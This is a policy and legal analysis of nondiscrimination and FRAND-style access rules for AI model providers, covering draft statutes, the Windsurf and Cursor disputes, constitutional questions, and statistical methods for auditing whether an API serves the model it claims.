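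The manufacturer may generally charge its costs plus a margin, and the amount may depend on the volume of data. But it may charge a small or medium-sized company only the direct cost of making the data available. Certified dispute bodies must normally decide within 90 days. These FRAND rules cover data that EU law already requires a company to share, so they don't entitle a deployer to a model's answers. But they show that a legislature can write the procedure for FRAND access into a statute and require lower prices for small buyers.

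### Do the reasons for FRAND apply to models?

Hold-up is less of a danger for deployers than for phone makers. A phone maker cannot replace a patented part of LTE with another company's invention and still comply with the standard. A deployer can often change models, although it may have to rewrite its instructions and test the product again. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) describes a pattern that regulators call "open early / closed late", in which a supplier attracts customers with generous access and restricts it once switching has become difficult. Anthropic's exclusion of OpenClaw from Claude subscriptions had a similar effect on people who had built their work around that tool.

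The risk would increase if one model became a standard in practice. Zapata Sevilla expects disputes over access if one company's closed model comes to dominate the market and AI becomes essential for competing in other markets. He adds that open-source models may reduce this dependence. FRAND is therefore better suited to a model that deployers cannot realistically replace than to one of several close competitors.

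Model providers have also not made the promise on which FRAND licensing depends. In Huawei v ZTE, the Court of Justice relied on the patent owner's promise to ETSI to license on FRAND terms, which gave other companies a legitimate expectation of getting a licence. A provider that publishes an API and a price list has not committed to keep selling access, so a court could not simply apply the patent cases to it.

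Supplying a model also costs much more than licensing a patent. A patent owner spends almost nothing when a licensee makes another million phones, whereas every model request uses scarce chips. During a shortage, the provider would need both FRAND prices and a fair way to ration capacity, such as reducing every customer's limits by the same percentage.

This difference in cost weakens the TCL court's rule about volume. Ericsson's costs gave it little reason to charge Apple less per phone than TCL. A deployer that commits to a large purchase in advance can save a model provider money, because the provider can buy or rent chips knowing somebody will pay for them. But a large customer may also get a discount because it can threaten to leave, and only the provider knows how much of the discount reflects lower costs.

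A court would have to obtain the private contracts and make them comparable. In TCL, experts "unpacked" licences that mixed royalties with lump sums and exchanges of patents. One kind of clause set a royalty of 1% of the phone's price with a minimum of $2, so a licensee would pay 1% on a $300 phone but 1.33% on a $150 phone. The experts for both sides reached broadly similar results for most companies, so the method can work when a court compels disclosure. But the case began in 2014 and still had no final royalty after the appeal in December 2019.

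### The $100 million customer and the start-up

Suppose a provider's list price is $10 per million tokens. A large deployer that commits to buy $100 million of usage at list prices gets 30% off, so it pays $7 per million tokens. A start-up that buys $1 million of usage pays the full $10.

The real discount may be smaller than 30%. If the large deployer must pay the $70 million regardless of use, and it uses only $80 million worth, it gets 12.5% off. If it uses $70 million worth, it gets no discount. A court that looked only at the advertised percentage would overstate the large deployer's discount.

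If the large deployer uses everything it bought, and its commitment saves the provider $1 per million tokens, the start-up's price depends on the rule and on how a court applies it.

| Rule | Start-up's price per million tokens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading, ignoring volume | $7 | It can claim the large deployer's price |
| Strict reading, allowing for cost | $8 | The provider may add back the $1 it saves on the large deployer |
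| Strict reading, with TCL's filter for small companies | Probably $10 | The start-up may be too small for the comparison |
| Most-favourable licence clause from ETSI's 1993 draft | $10 | It would have to take the whole contract, including the $100 million commitment |
| Unwired Planet, if $10 is fair | $10 | The provider need not extend an isolated discount |
| Unwired Planet, if a court finds that $8.50 is fair | $8.50 | Everyone can claim the fair price, and the large deployer keeps its $7 |

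The strict reading does not always help the start-up. The TCL court rejected volume as a reason for charging established companies different rates, but a company with a $1 million bill might not be compared with them at all. A deployer that spent $20 million would have a better claim. The provider could also comply by ending the large deployer's discount when its contract expired, which would leave the start-up's price at $10.

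Under the Unwired Planet reading, how common the discount is matters. A single cheap contract with a famous customer is weak evidence of the fair price. If the provider gives every large deployer 30% off $10, $7 looks more like the market price and $10 more like a surcharge for small customers. The provider could respond by publishing the discount and offering it to anyone who commits $100 million. A court would then have to decide whether that offer is really available to all when a start-up could never accept it.

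Suppose that running the model costs the provider $4 per million tokens, and that it charges its own product only this amount. Neither reading changes the start-up's price, because both compare prices only among outside customers. If a legislature extended the strict reading to the provider's product, every deployer could claim the $4 price. The provider would then earn nothing from its API towards the cost of training the model, and would have a strong reason to close the API.

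A legislature could instead require the provider to charge its own product the $10 list price. But the payment would only move money within one company, so it would make a difference only if the provider's retail prices also had to cover the charge.

Suppose the provider and both deployers each sell a $20 monthly subscription, and a typical subscriber uses 2.5 million tokens. After paying for the model, the provider has $10 left, the large deployer has $2.50, and the start-up has lost $5. Giving the start-up the same discount as the large deployer would leave it with $2.50, a quarter of what the provider keeps. If the provider's subscription had to cover the list price of the tokens used, the provider would have to raise the subscription to $25 or cut the list price to $8 per million tokens.

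## What would the proposed neutrality rules for AI do?

The draft statute in Ramzanali and Rajan's paper would forbid all model providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. Unlike FRAND terms, it would not regulate the general level of prices. Besanson and Celani would regulate only providers that deployers cannot easily replace. Narechania and Sitaraman consider stronger measures, including laws that prevent one company from owning both a platform and the businesses that depend on it.

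### The Vanderbilt draft, clause by clause

Ramzanali and Rajan adapted their general ban from section 202 of the Communications Act. A provider may not make "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in its charges, practices or services. They added a list suited to models, including speed, usage limits, uptime and the versions a customer can use. A deployer that received each new model a month late would therefore have a claim unless the provider had a good reason.

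The ban also covers customers that the provider owns or operates, has invested in, has received investment from, or has "a partnership or other affiliation" with. For example, OpenAI could not give Harvey higher usage limits than a similar legal startup merely because OpenAI's fund owns part of Harvey.

The draft then bans five specific practices:

- offering a bundle of model access and a product that isn't needed to provide the model;
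- favouring affiliates when computing capacity is limited;
- charging customers for switching models or for using several at once;
- using nonpublic business information from a deployer's app to compete with that app;
- making access conditional on any of these practices.

None of the five bans contains the word "unreasonable", so a provider could not defend itself by giving a good reason. This makes the bundling ban very broad. Google could not sell office software with Gemini included, even if it also sold the two separately. Ramzanali and Rajan say they worry that providers will force customers to buy other products to get model access, and a ban on compulsory bundles would address that.

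Providers would also have to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and service quality. If this covers private contracts, a start-up could see what the largest deployers pay. But a provider would not have to publish the response times each customer received, or give notice and reasons before cutting off a customer.

The draft has three exceptions. A provider does not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on certain government lists, such as sanctions lists. It also does not have to obstruct compliance with other laws or court orders. The third exception concerns fraud and security, and Ramzanali and Rajan seem to have worded it wrongly.

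### Problems in the drafting

The security exception begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require", followed by a list that includes protecting against malicious or fraudulent activity. Read literally, this means that a provider need not protect against fraud. To work as an exception, it would have to state that nothing *prevents* a provider from doing so. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intended this, because their paper calls for such an exception. A court might reach the same result by treating a security measure as reasonable discrimination, but an explicit exception would give providers more certainty when they suspend suspected fraudsters.

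The definition of a foundation model is also too wide. In their paper, Ramzanali and Rajan quote the usual definition, which requires broad training data and adaptability to many tasks. The draft requires neither and covers any AI component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, which would include a spam filter or a bank's credit-scoring model.

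There is no size threshold either. Anyone who offers such a model across state lines is a covered provider, so a two-person company that sells a plant-identification model would have to publish its prices and justify its discounts. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), a House bill on disclosing training data, is narrower. According to PolicyRisk, its definition would usually require at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A provider would be covered if, for example, its model was high-risk or had more than 10 million monthly users.

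It is also unclear whether the draft requires parity with the provider's own products. A subsidiary that buys API access is a customer, but Claude Code is not, because it is an Anthropic product rather than a company buying access. Ramzanali and Rajan want to cover such products, since they write that the principle includes a provider's "own uses". The draft's separate ban on undue preference for any "person" does not clearly cover them, because a product isn't a legal person. Congress avoided this problem in the interconnection statute by including the words "to itself". Without similar words, a provider might avoid the parity requirement by keeping its applications inside the company instead of in subsidiaries.

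The draft also has mistakes that are easier to fix. It uses "covered company" and "covered entity" without defining them, and it defines "artificial intelligence application" but never uses the term. Ramzanali and Rajan offer the text as a blueprint for legislative drafters, who would probably catch these mistakes.

The draft does not mention safeguards or monitoring. Its list of practices is open-ended, so a deployer could still complain that the provider applied stricter filters to the deployer's product than to a competitor's. The provider would have to argue that the two were not similarly situated or that the difference was reasonable, and the draft gives a court no guidance on which risks matter. Monitoring for misuse would remain legal, because the ban on using a deployer's information applies only when the provider uses it to compete.

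Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, treats model safety as a separate subject from nondiscrimination. The testimony, given to a Senate subcommittee in July, requested mandatory government testing of models before release as well as a nondiscrimination rule.

### Windsurf and Cursor under the draft

Ramzanali and Rajan write that under their rule Anthropic "would not have been able to curtail Windsurf's access to Claude". Windsurf would have had a better case than under antitrust law, because it would not have had to prove Anthropic's market power. Anthropic was already withholding direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 from Windsurf when it cut the company's capacity for older models, and it continued to supply other coding tools. The draft covers both access and version availability.

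Anthropic could reply that a company about to join OpenAI is not "similarly situated" to an independent one, a phrase the draft doesn't define. The rule's purpose favours Windsurf, since it would protect few deployers if a provider could refuse anyone with ties to a competitor. But a court might accept a narrower argument that a rival model developer could use its access to copy the model. Anthropic would then need evidence of that risk, and it publicly cited only capacity and the oddness of selling to OpenAI.

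The capacity explanation could count against Anthropic. Its spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and the draft forbids a provider from favouring customers with which it has a partnership when capacity is limited. If "partnership" includes ordinary supply contracts, Anthropic came close to admitting a violation. But Windsurf would then have been a partner too, and almost any way of rationing capacity would favour some partner. If the term covers only closer ties, the clause might not apply to this decision.

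Even a good claim by Windsurf might have come too late, because Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice and the draft contains no notice period, emergency procedure or penalty. Ramzanali and Rajan leave Congress to decide how to enforce the rules. They suggest the FTC, the FCC or a new digital regulator, possibly with lawsuits by state attorneys general and private parties. Unless Congress added a fast procedure, Anthropic could have cut off Windsurf before the dispute was decided.

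OpenAI had a stronger reason for dropping Cursor, because it concerned how the customer might use the models. OpenAI's notice links to a Forbes report that Musk had admitted xAI "distilled" OpenAI data. Distilling means training one model on the output of another. OpenAI could reasonably fear that SpaceX would use Cursor's access to do the same.

However, OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of any breach. It praised Cursor's team and noted that the two companies had worked together for nearly four years. The draft has no exception for past breaches by a customer or its sister companies. Correcting the security clause might not help OpenAI, since breaking a contract is not necessarily fraudulent or illegal. The case would therefore depend on whether the cut-off was "unreasonable".

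As under EU law, the December agreement with SpaceX would count against OpenAI, because it suggests that a stricter contract could have controlled the risk. But OpenAI also credited technical progress, which may not have been available in August. Withholding Astra until such protections were ready would be easier to defend than ending the supply of models Cursor was already using. The change-of-control clause would not settle the matter, because a contract does not normally override a statute.

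SpaceX would have duties too, because it sells access to its Grok models and owns Cursor. It would have to offer Cursor's competitors the same terms for Grok that it gives Cursor. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, warned before SpaceX bought Cursor that the two businesses would have an incentive to favour each other. The draft would not stop Cursor from steering its users towards Grok, because it regulates how a provider treats its customers, not how an application chooses its models.

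### Neutral Inference

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Besanson and Celani's proposal, "Neutral Inference", would apply only to a provider whose service meets three conditions:

1. Products depend on the service, and switching would require significant engineering work or make them measurably worse.
2. The provider, or a small group of providers, controls the service and also competes with its API customers.
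3. The provider can make its rivals' service worse without openly charging them more.

Before designating a provider, a regulator would look for dependence across many products, a lasting advantage over close substitutes, and expansion into major applications. Besanson and Celani do not require proof that the service is indispensable, so their test is easier to meet than the Bronner test. But they don't specify who would make the designation or how large the advantage must be.

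A designated provider would have three duties. It could not give its own products materially better service than similar outside customers, and it would have to offer similar buyers FRAND-style (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) terms. It would also have to keep records of how its models choose between outside services. If a user asked an assistant to book a restaurant, for example, the records would show which booking services it could have used, which it chose, and whether a commercial deal had influenced the choice.

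The first duty explicitly covers the provider's own products, so it avoids the Vanderbilt draft's uncertainty about who is a customer. It also allows differences that reflect "objective cost and risk drivers". This would let a provider take some safety measures, but Besanson and Celani do not explain which risks would count.

The main disagreement with Ramzanali and Rajan is about whether to wait for proof of dependence before imposing a rule. They cite Menlo Ventures figures in which OpenAI's share of spending on model APIs fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%. The market leader might change before a regulator finished investigating whether that leader's advantage was lasting.

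Ramzanali and Rajan argue that such changes do not protect deployers. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has a few months of great power after a major release. In the Senate, Ramzanali said the rule should apply "regardless of which company happens to be ahead". Their point is a good argument against requiring a long investigation, but it does not justify regulating spam filters. A threshold based on revenue or users would exclude small companies without requiring anyone to prove dominance.

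The two proposals would treat Cursor's case differently. According to 鲍's report on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*, Cursor's co-founder said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. Anthropic offered extra capacity on the day OpenAI gave notice. Cursor could still complain under the Vanderbilt draft, but under Neutral Inference its experience would be evidence that deployers could manage without OpenAI.

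### Separating models from applications

Narechania and Sitaraman draw on the law of railways, banks and utilities. Their strongest tool is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for instance, generally stopped railways from carrying goods produced by companies they had a stake in, so they had no reason to give those goods better service.

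They argue that separation is easier to enforce than nondiscrimination, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, the regulator must monitor prices and service or wait for complaints, and a deployer may be afraid to complain about a supplier it depends on. They therefore suggest that nondiscrimination may be a "second-best" answer to self-preferencing.

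A separated company can still choose its customers or overcharge them. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore combine separation with equal access and published prices, and sometimes with price regulation. Their other tools include public investment, publicly provided AI services, and rules that make it easier to move between cloud companies.

They mainly suggest separating cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it. For models and APIs, they suggest equal-access rules. If a legislature had also separated models from applications, OpenAI could not have agreed to buy Windsurf and SpaceX could not have bought Cursor, so neither dispute would have started. But OpenAI would have had to give up either ChatGPT or its models. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the centre's March 2026 paper *After the AI Crash* includes a "Glass-Steagall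 for AI" among reforms to consider after a financial crash, named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

| | Ramzanali and Rajan | Besanson and Celani | Narechania and Sitaraman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a model that meets the broad definition | Evidence that the provider is a gatekeeper | A decision to regulate a concentrated part of the industry |
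| Comparison | Similar customers, including affiliates; in-house products uncertain | Similar outside customers, and the provider's own products | All users and the provider's own businesses; none needed to enforce separation |
| Exceptions | Foreign adversaries, listed entities and other laws; security clause badly worded | Differences in cost and risk | "Limited exceptions" to open access, not specified |
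| Enforcement | Left to Congress | Audits, interim measures and penalties tied to inference revenue | Rules set in advance, with monitoring or complaints |

### Bills in Congress and the states

No member of Congress or state legislator appears to have introduced the Vanderbilt draft as a bill. In July 2026, Ramzanali was still asking senators to "consider" such a ban and cited the January paper as the full legislative recommendation.

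The closest bill to a neutrality rule for AI is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop large technology platforms from unfairly favouring their own products. Perlman (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reintroduce Bill To Rein In Big Tech Platforms* that its sponsors reintroduced it in the Senate on 11 June. According to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders introduce bipartisan online competition bill for Big Tech platforms*, its thresholds are $175 billion in annual revenue and a reach of 34% of US households. These would probably exclude OpenAI and Anthropic for now, but not Google.

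Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, said the bill would harm American innovation, according to the Miami Herald (2026). He pointed out that several companies had delayed AI tools in Europe because of the Digital Markets Act. That criticism concerns a law for the largest platforms, but a neutrality rule could also lead providers to delay products while they check whether their terms are legal.

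Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that states could act first, as California did on net neutrality, but Congress may prevent this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws. The bill's effect on a state neutrality law would depend on its final wording.

Ramzanali and Rajan also consider an FTC rule under the agency's unfair competition authority, but expect it would "surely lead to litigation". They have little faith in voluntary promises, because providers have no reason to limit themselves without political pressure. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

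### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts for its main feed as the company's own expression. In 303 Creative (2023), it held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. A model provider could argue that it also creates something expressive for each customer, because its training choices shape every answer.

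Courts have not settled whether a model's output is its provider's speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

A neutrality law has a better defence, however, because it would regulate whom a provider serves rather than what its model writes. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), law schools objected to a federal funding condition that required them to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. The Supreme Court upheld the condition because it regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. A provider that already sells the same model to a dozen coding tools would have difficulty showing that selling to one more expresses a message.

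This defence would be weaker if the law controlled how models behave. Requiring a provider to remove a safeguard for one deployer because it had done so for another would affect what the model writes. The D.C. Circuit upheld net neutrality in 2016 partly because broadband companies carry other people's words. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model, which composes its own text.

The publication duties would raise a smaller problem. Courts generally allow laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their services, such as prices. But in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A provider could object on similar grounds if it had to explain which political or sexual uses it refuses to serve.

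### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. A provider could argue that a neutrality law takes its property by making it run its model on its own chips for a customer it does not want. In Cedar Point Nursery (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking when California gave union organisers a right to enter farms. But the Court distinguished the farms from businesses that are open to the public, and a provider with a public API looks more like such a business.

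FCC v. Florida Power (1987) is an even closer comparison. Power companies had leased space on their poles to cable companies, and the FCC then reduced the rent. The Supreme Court found no physical taking, because the power companies had let the cable companies in voluntarily. Unlike the FCC's order, the Vanderbilt draft would not set the price. A provider could also close its API to everyone, unless a court counted the provider's own products as customers.

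Price regulation would be easier to challenge, because the Constitution forbids regulated rates so low that they confiscate a company's investment. When the Supreme Court restored the FCC's cost method for leased telephone networks in 2002, it rejected a takings argument partly because the incumbent phone companies had not shown that any actual rate was confiscatory. A model provider could show this more easily if a law let every deployer pay only the cost of running the model, because none of that revenue would help recover the cost of training it.

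## Can anyone check that a deployer gets the same model?

A nondiscrimination duty is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a provider has broken it. An outsider can often detect that a different model has answered for a few cents in query fees. They need thousands of tasks to show that the answers are slightly worse, and usually need the provider's records to find out why.

### What can differ under one model name

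When a deployer requests a model by name, the provider still controls at least seven things that affect the result.

| What can differ | Effect on the deployer | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Version | An older or retrained model may answer differently | Often detectable by comparing many answers |
| Numerical precision | Storing the model's parameters with fewer digits makes it cheaper to run and sometimes less accurate | Hard to detect if the loss of precision is small |
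| Hidden instructions | Text that the provider adds to each request can change the answers | Sometimes visible as extra input tokens |
| Reasoning budget | A model that may write less working before it answers does worse on hard problems | Partly, if the provider reports how many tokens the model used |
| Context length | The model may reject or ignore part of a long document | Easy: send a long document and ask about each part |
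| Queue priority | Low-priority requests wait longer when the provider is busy | Only the resulting delay |
| Error rate | The deployer has to resend failed requests | Exact, but only for the outsider's own requests |

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single odd answer proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole sets of answers, and much of the later work builds on their method. An auditor collects one set from the API and another from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings. The auditor then measures the distance between the two sets with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

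MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are two answers from the API, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a k that counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If the API runs the same model as the trusted copy, answers from different sources are about as similar as answers from the same source, and the MMD is close to zero.

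Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and every answer is one word. The trusted copy answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if both come from the trusted copy, and 50% of the time if both come from the API or one comes from each. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

To allow for chance, the auditor can use the kind of permutation test that Verizon proposed for telephone orders, shuffling answers between the two sets. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of those calculated after shuffling, the auditor concludes that the API is serving something different. With this threshold, an honest provider has a 5% risk of failing.

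In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages and an average of ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. They tested lower-precision versions of five open models, and versions with a hidden statistical watermark. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test was much less likely to detect models stored at half precision.

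They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one model through one company's API. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models, sold by nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints (35%) gave answers that differed from those of both the full-precision and half-precision versions of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says no provider learned of the work before publication.

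Anyone can run a trusted copy of Llama, but not of Claude or GPT. For those models, an auditor has to treat the provider's official API as the trusted copy, which is enough to catch a dishonest reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models and found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed check does not prove which model the reseller ran or that the reseller meant to deceive anyone.

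An auditor can't use the official API as a reference if the provider itself is under suspicion. But compliance with a nondiscrimination duty can be checked without comparing against the true model, because the duty only requires that similar customers get the same thing. Two deployers could send the same prompts at the same time from their own accounts and calculate the MMD between their answers. Both of these audits compared sellers instead, so their failure rates do not show that any provider discriminates between deployers.

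### Evasion and false accusations

A provider can defeat the MMD test by substituting only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a lower-precision copy. When 20% came from the copy, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise an auditor's fixed, repeated prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

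*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder for API providers to recognise. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the API, each only once, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy, then ranks the API's answer among the copy's 100. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the 100 ranks should spread out evenly, while bunched ranks indicate a different model.

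This test usually had more power than MMD, but for two of the three models neither test could reliably detect a copy stored at 8-bit precision. This test also needs the trusted copy's internal probabilities, so an outsider can't use it on Claude or GPT.

Honest providers can fail these tests too. Zhu and colleagues found that one company's API left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test flagged that API in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space.

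Hidden instructions cause more false alarms. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added such instructions to models that were otherwise unchanged. The MMD test wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, and the rank test did so 53% of the time. The paper's own test, which records which tool a model picks when several would do the job, such as three calendar apps, was wrong 7% of the time. Some of these false alarms could still be useful under a nondiscrimination duty. If a provider adds hidden instructions to one deployer's requests but not to a similar deployer's, it is treating them differently even though the model is the same. The instructions might be a legitimate safeguard, but the provider should have to explain them.

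Testing has also become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they tend to pick, so 50 answers to each of five questions form a fingerprint. For four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right in more than 99% of trials and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. Like the other tests, it can't tell a substitute model from another change in how the provider runs the service.

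The same fingerprints can reveal when a provider sends only some requests to a different model. Miao and colleagues estimate the share of requests that were switched, and *SLICE* (2026) updates such an estimate as each answer arrives. Both used simulated mixtures, so neither has detected this at a real provider.

To detect changes over time, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the MMD test. When they asked four companies about suspected changes, two refused to give details and two did not reply.

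Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, reveal these probabilities. Anthropic's API did not reveal them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model changes which one is more likely. Eight of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days, and one company's public changelog confirmed one of the changes.

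This kind of monitoring would suit a group of deployers. A change that reached all of them on the same day would probably be an ordinary update. If only one deployer's answers changed, that deployer would have good reason to ask why.

### How many tasks show that answers are worse?

A deployer also needs to know whether a different model is worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and accuracy on programming tasks (R² = 0.39). A deployer would therefore have to measure how often the model succeeds at real tasks to prove harm.

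Suppose a coding tool completes 60% of its tasks with the model that a similar deployer gets, but 57% with the model it gets itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs n tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / (0.60 − 0.57)² ≈ 4,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take many more tasks to detect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 385 tasks per group, while detecting a fall from 60% to 59% takes about 38,000.

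At $1 a task, testing for the three-point fall would cost about $8,400, and the deployer would have to repeat the test for each new model. Running the same tasks through both accounts reduces the number of runs needed. If the accounts got different results on 15% of tasks, about 1,300 tasks, each run once per account, would be enough.

### Measuring speed and refusals

Besanson and Celani would audit speed and refusals by comparing a provider's own products with outside customers in the same region, under the same load and on the same contracted tier. They suggest flagging a gap of more than 15% in the slowest response times, or in the share of requests the provider refuses, over a rolling seven-day window. The provider could justify the gap with documented, objective criteria.

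They measure the slowest responses by the 95th and 99th percentiles, the times within which 95% and 99% of responses arrive. Slow responses matter because a coding agent may send dozens of requests for one task. In a task with 50 requests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one response is among the slowest 1%.

An honest provider would sometimes exceed a fixed 15% threshold. Suppose the provider refuses 10 in every 10,000 requests from its own tool and 12 in every 10,000 from a deployer's. The gap is 20%, but a deployer that sends 10,000 requests a week would often see a gap this large by chance. Unlike the telephone regulators' z-test, the threshold doesn't account for the number of requests used to calculate each rate.

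The threshold would also miss real discrimination. A provider could permanently slow a deployer's responses by 14%, or it could double the deployer's refusals on the day of an important product launch, which would raise the weekly rate by only 14% if traffic was steady.

The controls can also hide discrimination. If a provider reserves its best tier for its own products, a comparison within each tier will not reveal it. Besanson and Celani acknowledge that a provider's own product may be faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same data centre as the model, sharing stored results with it, or sending requests through fewer systems. They would adjust for location and look at the gap that remains. But the provider may choose which customers it serves from the nearest data centre, so adjusting for location could hide the favouritism an auditor is looking for.

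These problems make the 15% figure more useful for starting an investigation than for proving a breach. An investigator could then ask how many requests were involved, whether the gap appeared at important moments, and who decided which tier and data centre each customer got.

### The Claude bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had worsened. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three causes Anthropic found. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted some output, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

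Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault in Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs caused different symptoms on each, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. The company also said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

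A deployer whose requests reached the faulty servers would have seen some answers get worse while the model's name and price stayed the same, much as if the provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model. The MMD test might not have detected the fault, since Cai and colleagues could not detect a 20% substitution with it, although corrupted text may be easier to spot than the output of a lower-precision copy.

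The best clue to motive is which customers were affected. Anthropic's incident report lists Claude Code and its consumer app among the affected services, which counts against the suspicion that the company was trying to handicap deployers. If a fault had affected only independent coding tools, outsiders could not have told from the model's answers alone whether it was deliberate.

An accidental fault can still lead to discrimination if the provider repairs its own products first. A duty could cover how quickly a provider fixes faults for each customer. This would avoid punishing providers for the faults themselves, and an investigator could check the repair dates without proving intent.

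### Why the provider's own product is hardest to test

Two deployers can send identical requests through the API, but an outsider can't send the same bare request through Claude Code because the tool adds its own instructions, selects which files the model sees and may set a different reasoning budget. Wang and colleagues' results show that added instructions alone can easily make one model look like two different models.

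An auditor could instead give Claude Code and an independent tool the same 4,200 programming tasks. If Claude Code did better, it might be because it runs on a better model or because the tool itself is better engineered. Competition is supposed to reward better engineering, so a regulator would not want to penalise it.

To check whether a deployer gets the same model, an auditor could in principle have used OpenCode's former method of accessing Claude through subscriptions. The auditor would have sent the same prompts through Claude Code's channel and through the API, then compared the answers and delays. Anthropic has blocked the method, but a regulator could require providers to give auditors a similar test channel.

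### Logs, auditors, proofs and a shared API

An investigator could use server logs to answer most of the questions that outside tests leave open. For each request, the provider could record the model version, precision, added instructions, reasoning budget and queue priority. The investigator could then see whether a coding company's requests had lower priority than the provider's own. The logs don't need to include the text of the requests, which would expose the work of the deployer's customers. But the provider writes the logs, so someone has to check that they are accurate. A regulator could pose as ordinary customers, much as KPMG posed as a telephone company in New York, then send requests and look for them in the logs.

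Outside auditors working on the provider's premises could also use a trusted copy of a closed model, which would make Zhu and colleagues' rank test possible for Claude or GPT. *DiFR* (2025) describes a more direct check based on the random seed, the number that determines which of its possible answers a model gives. An auditor who knows the seed can rerun a request and compare the two answers token by token. The provider must still supply the right model as the reference.

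A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can show a customer that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, so the customer would not have to trust the provider about which model ran. But Chauvin and colleagues (2025) note that one such system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy API.

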